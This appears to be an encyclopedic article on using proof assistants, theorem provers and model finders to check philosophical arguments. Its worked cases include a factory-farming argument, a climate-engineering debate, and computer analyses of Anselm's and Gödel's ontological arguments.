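# Automated reasoning in philosophy and its promise for AI-assisted moral reasoning

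## How a computer checks a philosophical argument

Automated reasoning is the branch of computer science that builds programs to draw and check logical inferences. It is used mainly in mathematics and to verify software and hardware, but since the 2000s a few philosophers and computer scientists have also applied it to philosophy. They write an argument in a formal language, with every premise and definition explicit, and have a program test whether the conclusion follows. They have done this with arguments for the existence of God, theories of abstract objects, systems of ethics and theorems about voting. Large language models can now do part of the translating and proving, which raises the question of whether the method could help with disputed moral questions that bear on how AI systems should behave.

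In the seventeenth century, Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz hoped for a universal formal language in which people could reason about metaphysics and morals much as they do about geometry. Benzmüller (2017), in *Universal Reasoning, Rational Argumentation and Human-Machine Interaction*, quotes the passage in which two disputing philosophers sit down at the abacus and say to each other, "Let us calculate." The programs now in use settle only whether a conclusion follows from given premises, not whether it is true. Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true.

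An argument is valid if its conclusion is true whenever its premises are all true. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are in fact true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives the example of an argument that all toasters are made of gold, that everything made of gold is a time-travel device, and that all toasters are therefore time-travel devices. This argument is valid but unsound, because its premises are false. Validity depends on the form of the sentences (all A are B, all B are C, so all A are C), and a program can test the form without any information about toasters. Soundness also depends on facts about the world or, in ethics, on what is right.

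### Three kinds of program

A proof assistant is a program in which people, or AI systems, write formal proofs that the machine checks step by step. Much of the philosophical work uses Isabelle/HOL, and Lean is popular among mathematicians. *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel, 2019) traces Isabelle's design to Robin Milner's LCF system of the 1970s. In this design, a small core called the kernel contains the rules of inference, and only the kernel can create an object of the type "theorem". A mistake in the code that searches for proofs therefore cannot turn a falsehood into a theorem. The design lowers the risk of error but does not remove it. Isabelle once accepted certain definitions that introduced contradictions, and its developers had to add checks against them.

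An automated theorem prover searches for a proof by itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Automated Reasoning* (2001), the search ends when the program finds a proof, establishes that there is none, or runs out of time or memory. Better programming can't rule out the last outcome for the richer logics, because no procedure decides every case in them. Isabelle's users can call outside provers through a tool called Sledgehammer. If one of them finds a proof, Sledgehammer takes only the list of facts it used (typically no more than eight), and Isabelle rebuilds the proof through its own kernel, so users don't have to trust the outside prover.

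A model finder looks for a countermodel, a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. A single countermodel shows that the conclusion does not follow. Isabelle's model finder, Nitpick, translates the search into a large problem of true-or-false choices and passes it to a program that specialises in solving such problems. If Nitpick finds no countermodel, the argument may still be invalid, because the search covers only small situations and finite fragments of infinite ones.

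These searches are often quick. In *Normative Conditional Reasoning as a Fragment of HOL* (2023), a study of the logic of conditional obligation, Nitpick took 15 seconds to find 40 models and countermodels, and Sledgehammer took 95 seconds to prove 34 formulas and six further implications. The study rates Nitpick's answers more informative because Nitpick displays the whole countermodel, while Sledgehammer lists only the facts used in a proof, without the derivation.

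### A small moral argument

Take an argument that many people would accept or reject at once, without looking at its structure:

1. Causing needless suffering is wrong.
2. Factory farming causes suffering.
3. Therefore, factory farming is wrong.

To formalize it, let S(x) stand for "x causes suffering", N(x) for "the suffering that x causes is needless", W(x) for "x is wrong", and f for factory farming. The first premise becomes ∀x ((S(x) ∧ N(x)) → W(x)), which means that for every x, if x causes suffering and the suffering is needless, then x is wrong. The second premise is S(f), and the conclusion is W(f).

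A model finder can refute this argument with a single object. Suppose f causes suffering that is not needless, and f is not wrong. The first premise is true because it applies only to needless suffering, and there is none. The second premise is also true, but the conclusion is false.

The countermodel shows a gap in the argument, which can be filled by adding the premise that the suffering factory farming causes is needless, N(f). A theorem prover can then prove the conclusion, and many provers would do so by assuming its opposite and deriving a contradiction. If factory farming is not wrong, then by the first premise S(f) and N(f) cannot both be true. S(f) is true by the second premise, so N(f) must be false. This contradicts the new premise, so the argument is valid.

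Anyone who rejects the conclusion now has to reject a premise, most obviously the one just added. How plausible each premise is depends on what "needless" means. If suffering is needless whenever people could survive without causing it, the added premise is fairly easy to defend, at least for people with other food to eat, but the first premise then implies that a good deal of sport and travel is wrong. If suffering is needless only when its benefits fail to justify it, hardly anyone will deny the first premise, and almost all of the moral dispute is about the added one. The program accepts the argument as valid on either reading. It also accepts a version that drops "needless" from the first premise, although that premise implies that dentists act wrongly when they cause pain.

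Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2020), in *Higher-order Logic as Lingua Franca*, met the same pattern in a real debate over climate engineering. They took their arguments from a study commissioned by the German research ministry. One argument was that climate engineering is wrong because ending it abruptly could cause catastrophic climate change. Nitpick found a countermodel. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller then added the premise that if climate engineering is possibly catastrophic, it is wrong, and the proof went through. This premise is a very strong rule of precaution, since it makes climate engineering wrong if catastrophe is merely possible, however improbable it is and however dangerous it would be to do nothing. The tools could test the premise once it was stated, but Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had to think of it themselves.

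Besides producing a proof or a countermodel, a check can show that the premises are inconsistent, meaning that they contradict each other. Suppose someone adds to the farming argument that no lawful practice is wrong and that factory farming is lawful. A prover can now derive both that factory farming is wrong and that it is not. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the argument is valid, but it can't be sound because its premises can't all be true. Users therefore also use a model finder to look for a situation in which all the premises are true, which shows that they are consistent. The prover LEO-II found that the premises of Gödel's argument for the existence of God, in its original form, are inconsistent.

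The fourth possible result is an unused premise. If the farming argument had also included a premise about the intelligence of pigs, the proof above would not use it, and disproving it would leave the argument as strong as before. But a premise used in one proof may not be needed in every proof. To show that it is, one removes the premise and looks for a countermodel.

No check establishes that the premises are true. A countermodel in which farm animals suffer for a good reason is not evidence that real farm animals do. As Paulson and colleagues stress, no system can determine whether a definition matches what its user had in mind. The faithfulness of a formalization, meaning how closely it matches the original argument, therefore remains a matter of interpretation.

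### Necessity and possible worlds

Many philosophical arguments depend on claims about what must be or could be the case, which the symbols used so far cannot express. Modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility, adds the symbols □ and ◇, so that □p means "necessarily p" and ◇p means "possibly p". Logicians usually interpret these symbols using possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. A sentence is true or false at a world, and some worlds are accessible from others, meaning that they count as possible from there. □p is true at a world w if p is true at every world accessible from w, and ◇p is true at w if p is true at some world accessible from w.

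What accessibility amounts to depends on the subject. For physical necessity, the accessible worlds are those that obey the actual laws of nature. In deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, they are usually the worlds where everything is as it ought to be. Different conditions on accessibility yield different logics, as Benzmüller (2025), in *Faithful Logic Embeddings in HOL*, sets out:

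| Condition on accessibility | Law that becomes valid | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Every world is accessible from itself | □p → p | What is necessary is true |
| If v is accessible from w, then w is accessible from v | p → □◇p | What is true is necessarily possible |
| Whatever is accessible in two steps is accessible in one | □p → □□p | What is necessary is necessarily necessary |

The basic logic K imposes none of these conditions. S4 imposes the first and third, and S5 imposes all three. The first condition would be a mistake in a logic of obligation, because people often break promises they ought to keep.

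The choice can decide whether an argument is valid. In the climate debate, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller also formalized the worry that society may prove unable to control a risky technology over long periods. The premises are that control could fail and that, if it does, a catastrophe is possible. The conclusion is that a catastrophe is possible. Nitpick found a countermodel to this simple-looking argument in K. The conclusion can fail at a world w if control breaks down at an accessible world v and the catastrophe happens at a world u that is accessible from v but not from w. The third condition in the table makes u accessible from w as well, and under that condition Isabelle proved the argument. Strengthening the logic repaired this argument, whereas the earlier one had needed a moral premise.

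### Running one logic inside another

Isabelle/HOL uses higher-order logic (HOL), which has no built-in worlds or boxes but allows statements about all properties as well as all things. First-order logic can express that every pig suffers, and HOL can also express that pigs and humans share every property that matters morally. Every expression in HOL has a type, such as truth value, individual, or function from one type to another. These types block paradoxes like Russell's set of all sets that do not contain themselves.

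The functions are what make the next step possible. Since a modal sentence can be true at one world and false at another, one can treat the proposition it expresses as a function from worlds to truth values. With R(w,v) for "v is accessible from w", and λw for "the function that takes each world w to", a few definitions suffice:

- ¬p is λw. ¬p(w)
- p ∧ q is λw. (p(w) ∧ q(w))
- □p is λw. ∀v (R(w,v) → p(v))
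- p is valid if ∀w p(w), that is, if p is true at every world

This is a shallow embedding. Every modal sentence becomes shorthand for a sentence of HOL, so Isabelle's existing tools apply to it directly. For example, the claim that □p → p is valid unfolds to ∀w (∀v (R(w,v) → p(v)) → p(w)). A model finder can return a counterexample with a single world, from which no world is accessible and at which p is false. □p is true at that world because there is no accessible world where p is false. If the user adds the assumption that every world is accessible from itself, the law has an immediate proof, since w is then one of the accessible worlds v.

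Plain truth values would not have been enough to distinguish propositions. *Many Logics, One Methodology* (Benzmüller, Kirchner and Pasetto, 2026) reports a countermodel from Nitpick with two worlds. One proposition is false at both worlds, and another is false at the first and true at the second. They have the same truth value at the first world, but they are different propositions because only one of them could have been true.

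The alternative is a deep embedding, which represents formulas as data and defines their truth separately. Logicians need it to study the formulas themselves, such as what happens when one variable is substituted for another. They can't do this in a shallow embedding, but reasoning in one is faster and easier to automate. Its results depend on the definitions being right, which researchers have proved by hand for many logics. In *First-Order Modal Logic in HOL*, Benzmüller and Kirchner (2026) used Isabelle to check such a proof for first-order modal logic, showing that a shallow and a deep embedding make exactly the same formulas valid. The machine-checked result has not yet been extended to higher-order modal logic, which Gödel's argument requires.

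### One tool, many logics

To change the logic, a user changes some definitions or a condition on R and keeps the same provers and model finder. This is useful because philosophers use many logics, and few have their own software. Benzmüller writes that there was no practical theorem prover for higher-order modal logic before the embeddings. Researchers have since embedded deontic and conditional logics, logics with more than two truth values, logics that tolerate contradictions, and free logics, which allow names that refer to nothing.

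Benzmüller and colleagues use this record to argue for logical pluralism, the view that the choice of logic should suit the subject and stay open to inspection and revision. They oppose "logical imperialism", the adoption of one foundation as the unquestioned basis for large bodies of formal work, because such a foundation can hide assumptions from those who later use it. They give the example of mathematical libraries that stipulate that 1/0 = 0, which makes it a theorem that all divisions by zero equal the same object. The convention is useful because it lets a program rewrite (x+y)/z as x/z + y/z without first checking that z is not zero. Benzmüller and colleagues do not want to abolish it, but they worry that people and AI systems that build on the library will mistake it for a truth about numbers.

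In metaphysics, such hidden assumptions can affect the very question being argued. The modal logic that Benzmüller and Kirchner formalized has the same individuals at every world, so it is a law of that logic that if there could have been a perfect being, then there is something that could have been a perfect being. A philosopher who thinks other individuals might have existed instead of the actual ones will want a logic without that law, and anyone arguing about God's existence should at least know whether their logic includes it.

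The danger of being free to choose the logic is that an author can look for one that makes a favoured argument valid, as the argument about losing control of a technology illustrates. A condition on accessibility can play the same role as a premise, and opponents may contest it in the same way. The pluralism is also limited, because Benzmüller and colleagues define all their logics inside one classical logic, HOL. They defend that choice on practical grounds, mainly the quality of HOL's tools, and say that their method could use another base.

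## Anselm's argument reduced to one premise

Around 1077 Anselm of Canterbury, a Benedictine monk, tried to prove by reasoning alone that God exists. The argument takes up a few lines in the second chapter of his *Proslogion*. God, Anselm writes, is something than which nothing greater can be imagined. A fool who denies that God exists still understands this phrase, and what people understand is in their understanding, as a picture is in a painter's mind before the painter paints it. Suppose that this thing is only in the understanding. Then people can imagine it existing in reality too, which is greater. They would be imagining something greater than the thing than which nothing greater can be imagined, which is a contradiction. So the thing exists in reality as well.

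### Being and existing

Oppenheimer and Zalta (1991), in *On the Logic of the Ontological Argument*, rebuilt Anselm's argument without modal logic, though many interpreters have read it as an argument about possibility and necessity. Their version depends on a distinction between there being a thing and that thing existing. In their notation, ∃x means only "there is an x", which includes things that are only in the understanding, and a separate predicate, E!x, means that x exists in reality. Zalta's theory of abstract objects relies on the same distinction. Philosophers who think that whatever there is exists will not accept the argument in this form.

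Let Cx stand for "x can be conceived" and Gxy for "x is greater than y". Let d be short for "the conceivable thing than which nothing greater can be conceived", which is how Oppenheimer and Zalta define God. The argument then needs three non-logical premises, meaning premises that logic alone does not guarantee:

- **Premise 1:** ∃x(Cx ∧ ¬∃y(Gyx ∧ Cy)). There is a conceivable thing such that nothing conceivable is greater.
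- **Connectedness:** ∀x∀y(Gxy ∨ Gyx ∨ x = y). Of any two different things, at least one is greater than the other.
- **Premise 2:** ¬E!d → ∃y(Gyd ∧ Cy). If d does not exist, something conceivable is greater than d.

The phrase that d abbreviates is a definite description, a phrase of the form "the so-and-so". Some descriptions, such as "the largest number", pick out nothing, so Oppenheimer and Zalta used a free logic, which allows for empty descriptions. In their logic, a simple sentence containing an empty description, such as "the largest number is even", is false. They also proved that if a description picks something out, that thing fits the description. They treated this result as central to Anselm's reasoning, although it sounds trivial.

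Premise 1 guarantees that at least one thing fits the description. Connectedness ensures that at most one does, because if two things fitted it, one would be greater than the other. So d picks out exactly one thing, and nothing conceivable is greater than it. If d did not exist, Premise 2 would imply that something conceivable is greater than d. That is a contradiction, so d exists.

The proof doesn't require greatness to form a ranking. Among lesser things, a could be greater than b, b greater than c, and c greater than a. The same proof also works if we replace existence with omnipotence or any other perfection.

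### What PROVER9 found

Branden Fitelson and Edward Zalta applied the theorem prover PROVER9 to metaphysics in "Steps Toward a Computational Metaphysics" (2007). They used it to prove theorems about situations and possible worlds, as Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta (2019) report in *Computer Science and Metaphysics*. They also found an error in a theorem about Plato's Forms that Zalta and a co-author had left as an exercise for readers. PROVER9 accepts only first-order logic, so users have to translate richer claims into it. To express "what is necessary is true", for instance, they have to treat propositions and worlds as two sorts of object and add a predicate meaning that a proposition is true at a world.

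PROVER9 has no notation for definite descriptions either. For *A Computationally-Discovered Simplification of the Ontological Argument* (2011), Oppenheimer and Zalta replaced them with a predicate meaning "x is the F" and entered all three premises. PROVER9 found a proof by contradiction that used Premise 2 as its only non-logical premise, without Premise 1 or connectedness.

Studying this output led Oppenheimer and Zalta to a new derivation in their original notation. Oppenheimer and Zalta (2017), in *A Computational Implementation of the Ontological Argument (Corrected)*, set it out in steps that come to this:

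1. Suppose that d does not exist.
2. By Premise 2, something conceivable is greater than d. Call it h.
3. "h is greater than d" is a simple sentence, and it would be false if d picked out nothing. So there is such a thing as d.
4. What a description picks out fits the description. So nothing conceivable is greater than d.
5. This contradicts step 2, so d exists.

Step 3 replaces Premise 1 and connectedness, which were used to show that the description picks something out. Oppenheimer and Zalta had chosen a free logic in 1991 to assure readers that no formal device guaranteed this. But the rule that simple sentences with empty descriptions are false lets Premise 2 guarantee it.

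The derivation also shows how much Premise 2 assumes. Its second half, that something conceivable is greater than d, can never be true. If there is no such thing as d, it is false because the description of d picks out nothing, and if there is, it is false because that description rules out anything conceivable being greater. A conditional with a false second half is true only if its first half is also false. The first half of Premise 2 is that d does not exist, so the premise is true if and only if d exists, which makes it equivalent to the conclusion in this logic. The same was true of the 1991 version, but two further premises made the equivalence hard to see.

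*Three Approaches to AI–Religion Research*, an introduction to the field for philosophers and theologians, quotes Oppenheimer and Zalta's judgement that Premise 2 of the short version is questionable and that, without independent support for it, the argument fails to show that God exists. They claimed that the short version makes it clearer where the argument's soundness is in doubt. That seems right, and it is useful, but more to the critic than to the believer.

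### Faults in the translation

PROVER9 supports neither free logic nor descriptions, so Oppenheimer and Zalta had to reformulate the argument by hand, as the computer scientist John Rushby notes in *Computational Metaphysics*. In "Prover9's Simplification Explained Away" (2012), Paweł Garbacz replied that the simplification came from errors in that reformulation.

Oppenheimer and Zalta conceded much of this in 2017. They had used one formula for two claims. They had also introduced a name for God, with an axiom stating that its bearer is the thing than which nothing greater can be conceived. In PROVER9, every name has a bearer, so the input already implied that there is such a thing, which Premise 1 was supposed to establish. With the input corrected, the proof needs all three premises. The five-step derivation is still valid, since it doesn't depend on the program, but it is not the proof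 that PROVER9 found.

However, the corrected input also changes Premise 2. The premise is now that if nothing both fits the description and exists, then *for anything that fits the description* there is something greater and conceivable. If nothing fits the description, the new premise is trivially true, whereas the 1991 premise is false. So PROVER9 needs the other premises again partly because Premise 2 is now weaker.

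Oppenheimer and Zalta later adopted a similar wording openly. According to *Three Approaches to AI–Religion Research*, their 2021 version is that, for every x, if nothing conceivable is greater than x, and x does not exist, then something conceivable is greater than x. This is an improvement because people who think that nothing fits Anselm's phrase can now accept the premise. But if nothing conceivable is greater than x, the premise still makes x's nonexistence contradictory. It therefore amounts to the claim that anything than which nothing greater can be conceived exists, and someone who grants Premise 1 but doubts that God exists will deny that claim.

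Ted Parent, in *On the PROVER9 Ontological Argument* (2015), first offers the theist a reply to Oppenheimer and Zalta's own doubts, then raises a different objection, that a being can be conceivable without being possible. People conceived of squaring the circle with ruler and compass for two thousand years before Ferdinand von Lindemann proved it impossible. If Anselm's being is also conceivable but impossible, it doesn't exist, and Premise 2 in its 1991 form is false. Oppenheimer and Zalta correctly said in 1991 that no step of the derivation depends on the logic of possibility, but Parent's objection concerns whether the premises are true.

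Parent also concludes that a proof from fewer premises is sometimes worse as an argument, and Anselm's case supports this. With three premises, a reader can ask separately whether there is anything than which nothing greater can be conceived, and whether any two things, such as a glacier and a string quartet, can be compared in greatness. The one-premise version makes the first question part of Premise 2, where it is easy to miss. In the extreme case, the only premise is that God exists, so the argument is valid but assumes its conclusion.

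### Testing for a begged question

An argument begs the question if it assumes what it sets out to prove. David Lewis concluded in 1970 that all ontological arguments are either invalid or question-begging, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Arguments*. Rushby (2020), in *A Mechanically Assisted Examination of Vacuity and Question Begging*, made this charge against Anselm testable with PVS, a proof assistant that engineers mainly use to check software and hardware designs.

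Rushby's basic definition is that a suspect premise Q strictly begs the question if it is equivalent to the conclusion C, given the remaining premises P. In a valid argument, P and Q already imply C, so the user only needs to keep P and try to prove "C implies Q" as a new theorem in PVS.

For Oppenheimer and Zalta's argument, Rushby uses a more general form of Premise 2, that for anything that does not exist in reality, there is something greater. PVS confirms that this premise follows from the conclusion. Suppose that the greatest being, g, exists, and take any x that does not. Then g and x are different, so by connectedness one is greater than the other. Nothing is greater than g, so g is greater than x. The premise therefore strictly begs the question, as Garbacz had noticed earlier.

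Günther Eder and Esther Ramharter argued in 2015 that Anselm meant "something than which nothing is greater", not "the thing", so they did not assume connectedness. Without that assumption, the reverse proof fails. If there are two beings, one real and one not, and neither is greater than the other, the conclusion is true and the premise is false. For such versions, Rushby calls a premise weakly question-begging if a light and plausible addition to P, here connectedness, makes the premise and conclusion equivalent again.

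Eder and Ramharter preferred a different premise, that whatever exists is greater than whatever doesn't. Rushby took the proof through its routine steps without this premise. PVS still had to show that one thing that exists is greater than another that does not. When he had PVS generalize this remaining step, it returned the missing premise. He calls such a premise indirectly question-begging because it looks as if someone found it by working backwards from the conclusion. The philosopher Douglas Walton had already objected to the same premise because it makes a speck of dust greater than Paul Bunyan, the lumberjack of American folklore.

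Rushby also tested two versions in higher-order logic, one by Eder and Ramharter and the other his own simplification of a version by Richard Campbell. In both, one being is greater than another if it has all the other's "greater-making" properties and at least one more.

| Version | Suspect premise | Rushby's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Oppenheimer and Zalta | For anything that doesn't exist, there is something greater | Strict |
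| Eder and Ramharter, first version | The same | Weak |
| Eder and Ramharter, second version | Whatever exists is greater than whatever doesn't | Indirect |
| Eder and Ramharter, higher-order | For any set of greater-making properties, some being has exactly those | Indirect |
| Campbell, simplified | For anything that doesn't exist, there is something just like it that does | Indirect |

The last premise is hard to believe because, taken literally, it implies that there is a real being with all of Sherlock Holmes's greater-making properties. Anselm claimed only that people can *imagine* the thing existing in reality, but this non-modal version turns that into the claim that there is a real one. Rushby thinks modal logic better captures this part of Anselm's reasoning.

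The tests also flag arguments that seem good. Suppose a detective learns that only the butler and the cook had a key, infers that one of them did it, then clears the cook and accuses the butler. Once the cook is cleared, "the butler or the cook did it" is equivalent to "the butler did it", so the first premise strictly begs the question. Rushby accepts this result for arguments of this form because he thinks we should judge a premise after taking in the others. This defence is weak because the detective had evidence for the first premise before clearing anyone.

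Oppenheimer and Zalta objected that begging the question is a fault of whole arguments, not of premises. Rushby answers that philosophers, including Lewis, have long directed the charge at particular premises. He concedes that his tests flag too many premises, and that a person has to decide which ones are really at fault. For Anselm's argument, the decision depends on whether anyone could have a reason to accept the premise without already believing the conclusion. Anselm did offer a reason, that existing in reality makes a thing greater, and Rushby allows that the original wording is still somewhat persuasive because of it.

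Rushby thinks a second defect, vacuity, is more serious. In Eder and Ramharter's first version, "something is greater than x" means the same as "x is not God", so the suspect premise becomes "whatever doesn't exist is not God". PVS can then derive the conclusion without using the definition of God. Any other term could replace "God" in the proof, including "the most perfect island", which Anselm's contemporary Gaunilo used to parody the argument. Oppenheimer and Zalta's version doesn't quite reduce to this form, because PVS needs the definition to establish that only one being fits the description.

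A defender can reply that replacing the word may make the premises false even though the argument stays valid. Some of Anselm's defenders say that an island could always be better, so there is no island than which none is greater. This reply answers the parody, but it concedes that a valid form is not enough, and the defender still has to show that the premises are true of God. They are certainly true of other things. In an earlier study, Rushby used PVS to show that the premises are consistent, with a model in which the thing than which there is no greater is the number zero.

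## Gödel's argument: a hidden contradiction and three open questions

Critics of Anselm often object that he assumed God could exist. The logician Kurt Gödel tried to prove this. He wrote his argument in higher-order modal logic, which has symbols for necessity and possibility and also allows statements about all properties.

In the spring of 1970, Gödel met the logician Dana Scott at Princeton and asked him in confidence to preserve some papers in case Gödel fell ill and died. One of them contained a brief sketch of the argument. Scott soon presented a slightly different version in a seminar without Gödel's permission, and word of the argument spread. Benzmüller and Scott (2025), in *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument*, report that Scott is still embarrassed about presenting it. They use Isabelle to examine both his version and a fuller 1970 manuscript later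 found among Gödel's papers.

### The axioms and the proof

The argument has one undefined term, "positive". P(φ) means that the property φ is positive, and only the axioms restrict what that could amount to. Scott's version has three definitions:

- **God-like:** G(x) ≡ ∀φ (P(φ) → φ(x)). A God-like being has every positive property.
- **Essence:** φ ess x ≡ φ(x) ∧ ∀ψ (ψ(x) → □∀y (φ(y) → ψ(y))). An essence of x is a property that x has and that necessarily implies every property of x.
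- **Necessary existence:** NE(x) ≡ ∀φ (φ ess x → □∃y φ(y)). Something has necessary existence if, for each of its essences, there must be something with that essence.

It also has five axioms (the names are not Scott's, who numbered them):

- **Opposites:** P(¬φ) ↔ ¬P(φ). Of a property and its negation, exactly one is positive.
- **Implication:** (P(φ) ∧ □∀x (φ(x) → ψ(x))) → P(ψ). Whatever a positive property necessarily implies is positive.
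- **God-likeness:** P(G). Being God-like is positive.
- **Stability:** P(φ) → □P(φ). Positive properties are necessarily positive.
- **Existence:** P(NE). Necessary existence is positive.

The proof takes five steps:

1. For every positive property, there could be something that has it. Suppose that φ is positive but nothing could have it. Then it is trivially necessary that everything with φ also has ¬φ. By Implication, ¬φ is positive too, which contradicts Opposites.
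2. Being God-like is positive, so there could be a God-like being.
3. Being God-like is an essence of any God-like being g. Take any property ψ of g. It must be positive, because otherwise Opposites would make ¬ψ positive and g would have ¬ψ. By Stability, ψ is also positive at every accessible world, so any God-like being there has it.
4. By Existence, g has necessary existence. So if there is a God-like being at some world, there is one at every world accessible from it.
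5. By step 2, there is a God-like being at some world v accessible from ours. If accessibility is symmetric, our world is accessible from v. By step 4, there is then a God-like being at our world, and so at every world accessible from ours.

Benzmüller and the logician Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo verified Scott's version by computer in 2014. Only step 5 requires a condition on accessibility, and symmetry is enough, although philosophers usually assume the stronger logic S5. Without symmetry, Nitpick finds a countermodel with two worlds. A God-like being exists at a world accessible from ours, but our world is not accessible from that one, so it does not follow that the being exists in ours.

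The proof would work equally well for another reading of "positive". Benzmüller and Scott rewrote the axioms in terms of negative properties and used Isabelle to prove that a being with every negative property must exist. This Evil-like being apparently has the same properties as Gödel's God-like one, since only the label has changed. Anyone who wants the argument to support belief in a good God therefore needs a separate reason to think that the properties satisfying the axioms are the good ones.

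### The contradiction in Gödel's manuscript

Gödel's manuscript differs from Scott's version in two ways. Instead of the axiom that God-likeness is positive, it has the axiom that the conjunction of two positive properties is positive, which a footnote extends to "any number of summands". Its definition of essence lacks the clause φ(x), so an essence of x need not be a property of x. Scott added the clause because he found it natural.

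The omission turned out to be fatal. As Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo, in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument*, report, the theorem prover LEO-II derived a contradiction from Gödel's axioms in 2013, some forty years after philosophers had begun to discuss them. In words, the derivation comes to this:

1. Take the empty property, which nothing could have, such as being different from oneself. It is trivially necessary that whatever has it also has any other property you like. By Gödel's definition, the empty property is therefore an essence of everything.
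2. Necessary existence is positive, so there could be something that has it. Let x be such a thing, at an accessible world v.
3. The empty property is an essence of x. Since x has necessary existence at v, something has the empty property at every world accessible from v. Nothing can have it, so no world is accessible from v.
4. The axioms hold at every world, including v. So at v, too, necessary existence is positive and there could be something that has it. This requires a world accessible from v, which contradicts step 3.

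The derivation uses only Opposites, Implication, Existence, and the definitions of essence and necessary existence. It makes no assumption about accessibility, so a critic can't avoid its conclusion by moving from S5 to a weaker logic such as K.

LEO-II produced its refutation in a different form, which Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo took a long time to understand and verify. They had to rebuild it in Isabelle to do so. In the rebuilt proof, step 1 is a separate lemma, the "empty essence lemma", and the contradiction then follows quite easily.

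A reader of such a proof mainly needs to know which properties replace φ and ψ. *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4* (2026) repeats the refutation in a second proof assistant, and *Proofs Without Nominals* (Benzmüller, 2026) lists the two most complex properties the refutation uses. The first is the property of being an x such that, if the empty property is an essence of x, then necessarily something has the empty property. Necessary existence implies this property by definition, so it is positive by Implication. The second is the property of being at a world from which no world is accessible. By the empty essence lemma, the first property implies the second, so the second is also positive. It would then be possible for something to be at such a world, which step 4 rules out.

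The philosopher Robert Adams had come close to finding the contradiction in 1995, in his introduction to the published manuscript. He noted that a property necessarily false of everything would be an essence of everything, and that unwelcome conclusions followed, but he did not call the axioms inconsistent. Annika Kanckos and Tim Lethen later found the missing clause in some of Gödel's earlier notes. Benzmüller and Scott leave open whether Gödel dropped it on purpose. Restoring the clause makes the axioms consistent, so the contradiction refutes the manuscript's version of the argument, not the general idea.

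Benzmüller and Scott found a second repair, which keeps Gödel's definition of essence but changes what "necessarily implies" means, so that the empty property no longer implies anything. This also makes the axioms consistent, though Nitpick found a strange model of them in which the only individual does not exist and the empty property is positive.

With either repair, Gödel's footnote becomes important. The provers could not derive the possibility of a God-like being from the axiom about pairs of properties. The footnote extends that axiom to any number of positive properties, so the conjunction of all of them, which is what being God-like means, is also positive. Scott's version assumes as an axiom that being God-like is positive.

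### Modal collapse

Even the consistent versions imply that whatever is true is necessarily true (p → □p). Philosophers call this modal collapse, and Jordan Howard Sobel pointed it out in 1987.

Suppose it is raining in Lisbon. Gödel's argument implies that a God-like being g exists at our world, and g is such that it is raining in Lisbon. This is a property only in a thin sense, but higher-order logic counts it as one. Being God-like is an essence of g, so it necessarily implies all of g's properties, including this one. Therefore, at every accessible world, any God-like being is such that it is raining in Lisbon. The argument also implies that a God-like being exists at each of those worlds, so it is raining in Lisbon at all of them.

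If even one thing could have gone differently, the collapse proves that at least one axiom is false. It also makes the conclusion uninteresting, because if every truth is necessary, the necessity of God's existence is nothing special. Benzmüller, Weber and Woltzenlogel Paleo add in *Computer-Assisted Analysis of the Anderson-Hájek Ontological Controversy* that the collapse can be read as a result against free will.

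Srećko Kovač has argued that Gödel intended the collapse, and Benzmüller and Scott find this reasonable. Even if Gödel did intend it, his argument is of no use to the many theists who believe that God freely chose to create the world.

Much of the trouble comes from Opposites, which requires either "being such that it is raining in Lisbon" or its negation to be positive. Few people would call either of them a perfection. Benzmüller and Scott confirmed that the positive properties form what mathematicians call an ultrafilter, a collection that contains whatever its members imply and the conjunction of any two members, excludes the empty property, and contains exactly one of each property and its negation. The last condition requires one of the two Lisbon properties to be positive.

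### Versions without the collapse

In 1990 C. Anthony Anderson weakened Opposites, so that a property and its negation can't both be positive but can both fail to be positive. He also changed two definitions. A God-like being is now one whose necessary properties are exactly the positive ones, and an essence of x implies exactly the properties that x has *necessarily*. If it could have been dry in Lisbon, g does not necessarily have the property of being such that it is raining there, so the derivation of the collapse fails. Nitpick confirmed that the collapse no longer follows by finding a countermodel to p → □p with two worlds and two individuals.

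Melvin Fitting avoided the collapse in a different way, which Benzmüller and Fuenmayor compared with Anderson's in *Computer-supported Analysis of Positive Properties, Ultrafilters and Modal Collapse* (2019). Fitting applies "positive" to fixed sets of things rather than to properties that may apply to different things at different worlds. If it is raining in Lisbon, the set of things such that it is raining there is the set of all things. That set contains no information about the weather at other worlds, so the collapse doesn't follow.

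The Czech logician Petr Hájek claimed that Stability and Existence follow from the other axioms in Anderson's version. Anderson and Michael Gettings replied that they follow only if the same individuals exist at every world, whereas Anderson's theory allows individuals to vary between worlds. Hájek apparently accepted the reply, since his next version let individuals vary and kept both axioms.

Benzmüller and colleagues checked the dispute with automated provers and found that Hájek had been right the first time. In Anderson's theory both axioms follow from the others, whether or not the individuals vary from world to world, although the proof of Stability requires accessibility to be symmetric and transitive. In Hájek's next version neither axiom follows from the rest, but he didn't need to keep them, because the argument for God's existence works without them. The tools suited this dispute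 because it was about what follows from what, and both men had written their axioms precisely enough to test.

A further result is less secure. Anderson remarked in a footnote that only two of his quantifiers need to be restricted to things that exist at the world in question. Benzmüller and colleagues tested this mixed version, and Nitpick found a countermodel to the conclusion that a God-like being necessarily exists. They say the two restricted quantifiers are in the definition of essence and the conclusion. But in the passage that Benzmüller and Scott later quote, Anderson names the definition of *necessary existence* and the conclusion. If they tested the version they describe, the countermodel applies to a theory that Anderson did not propose.

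### A much shorter argument

Benzmüller (2022), in *A Simplified Variant of Gödel's Ontological Argument*, used the provers to look for simpler premises. He ended up with a version that needs neither essence nor necessary existence and has three axioms:

- Being different from oneself is not positive.
- If φ is positive and everything with φ has ψ, then ψ is positive: (P(φ) ∧ ∀x (φ(x) → ψ(x))) → P(ψ).
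- Being God-like is positive.

Suppose that φ is positive but nothing has it. Then, trivially, everything with φ is different from itself, so being different from oneself is positive, which the axioms rule out. Every positive property therefore belongs to something. Since being God-like is positive, there is a God-like being, and because the axioms hold at every world, every world has one.

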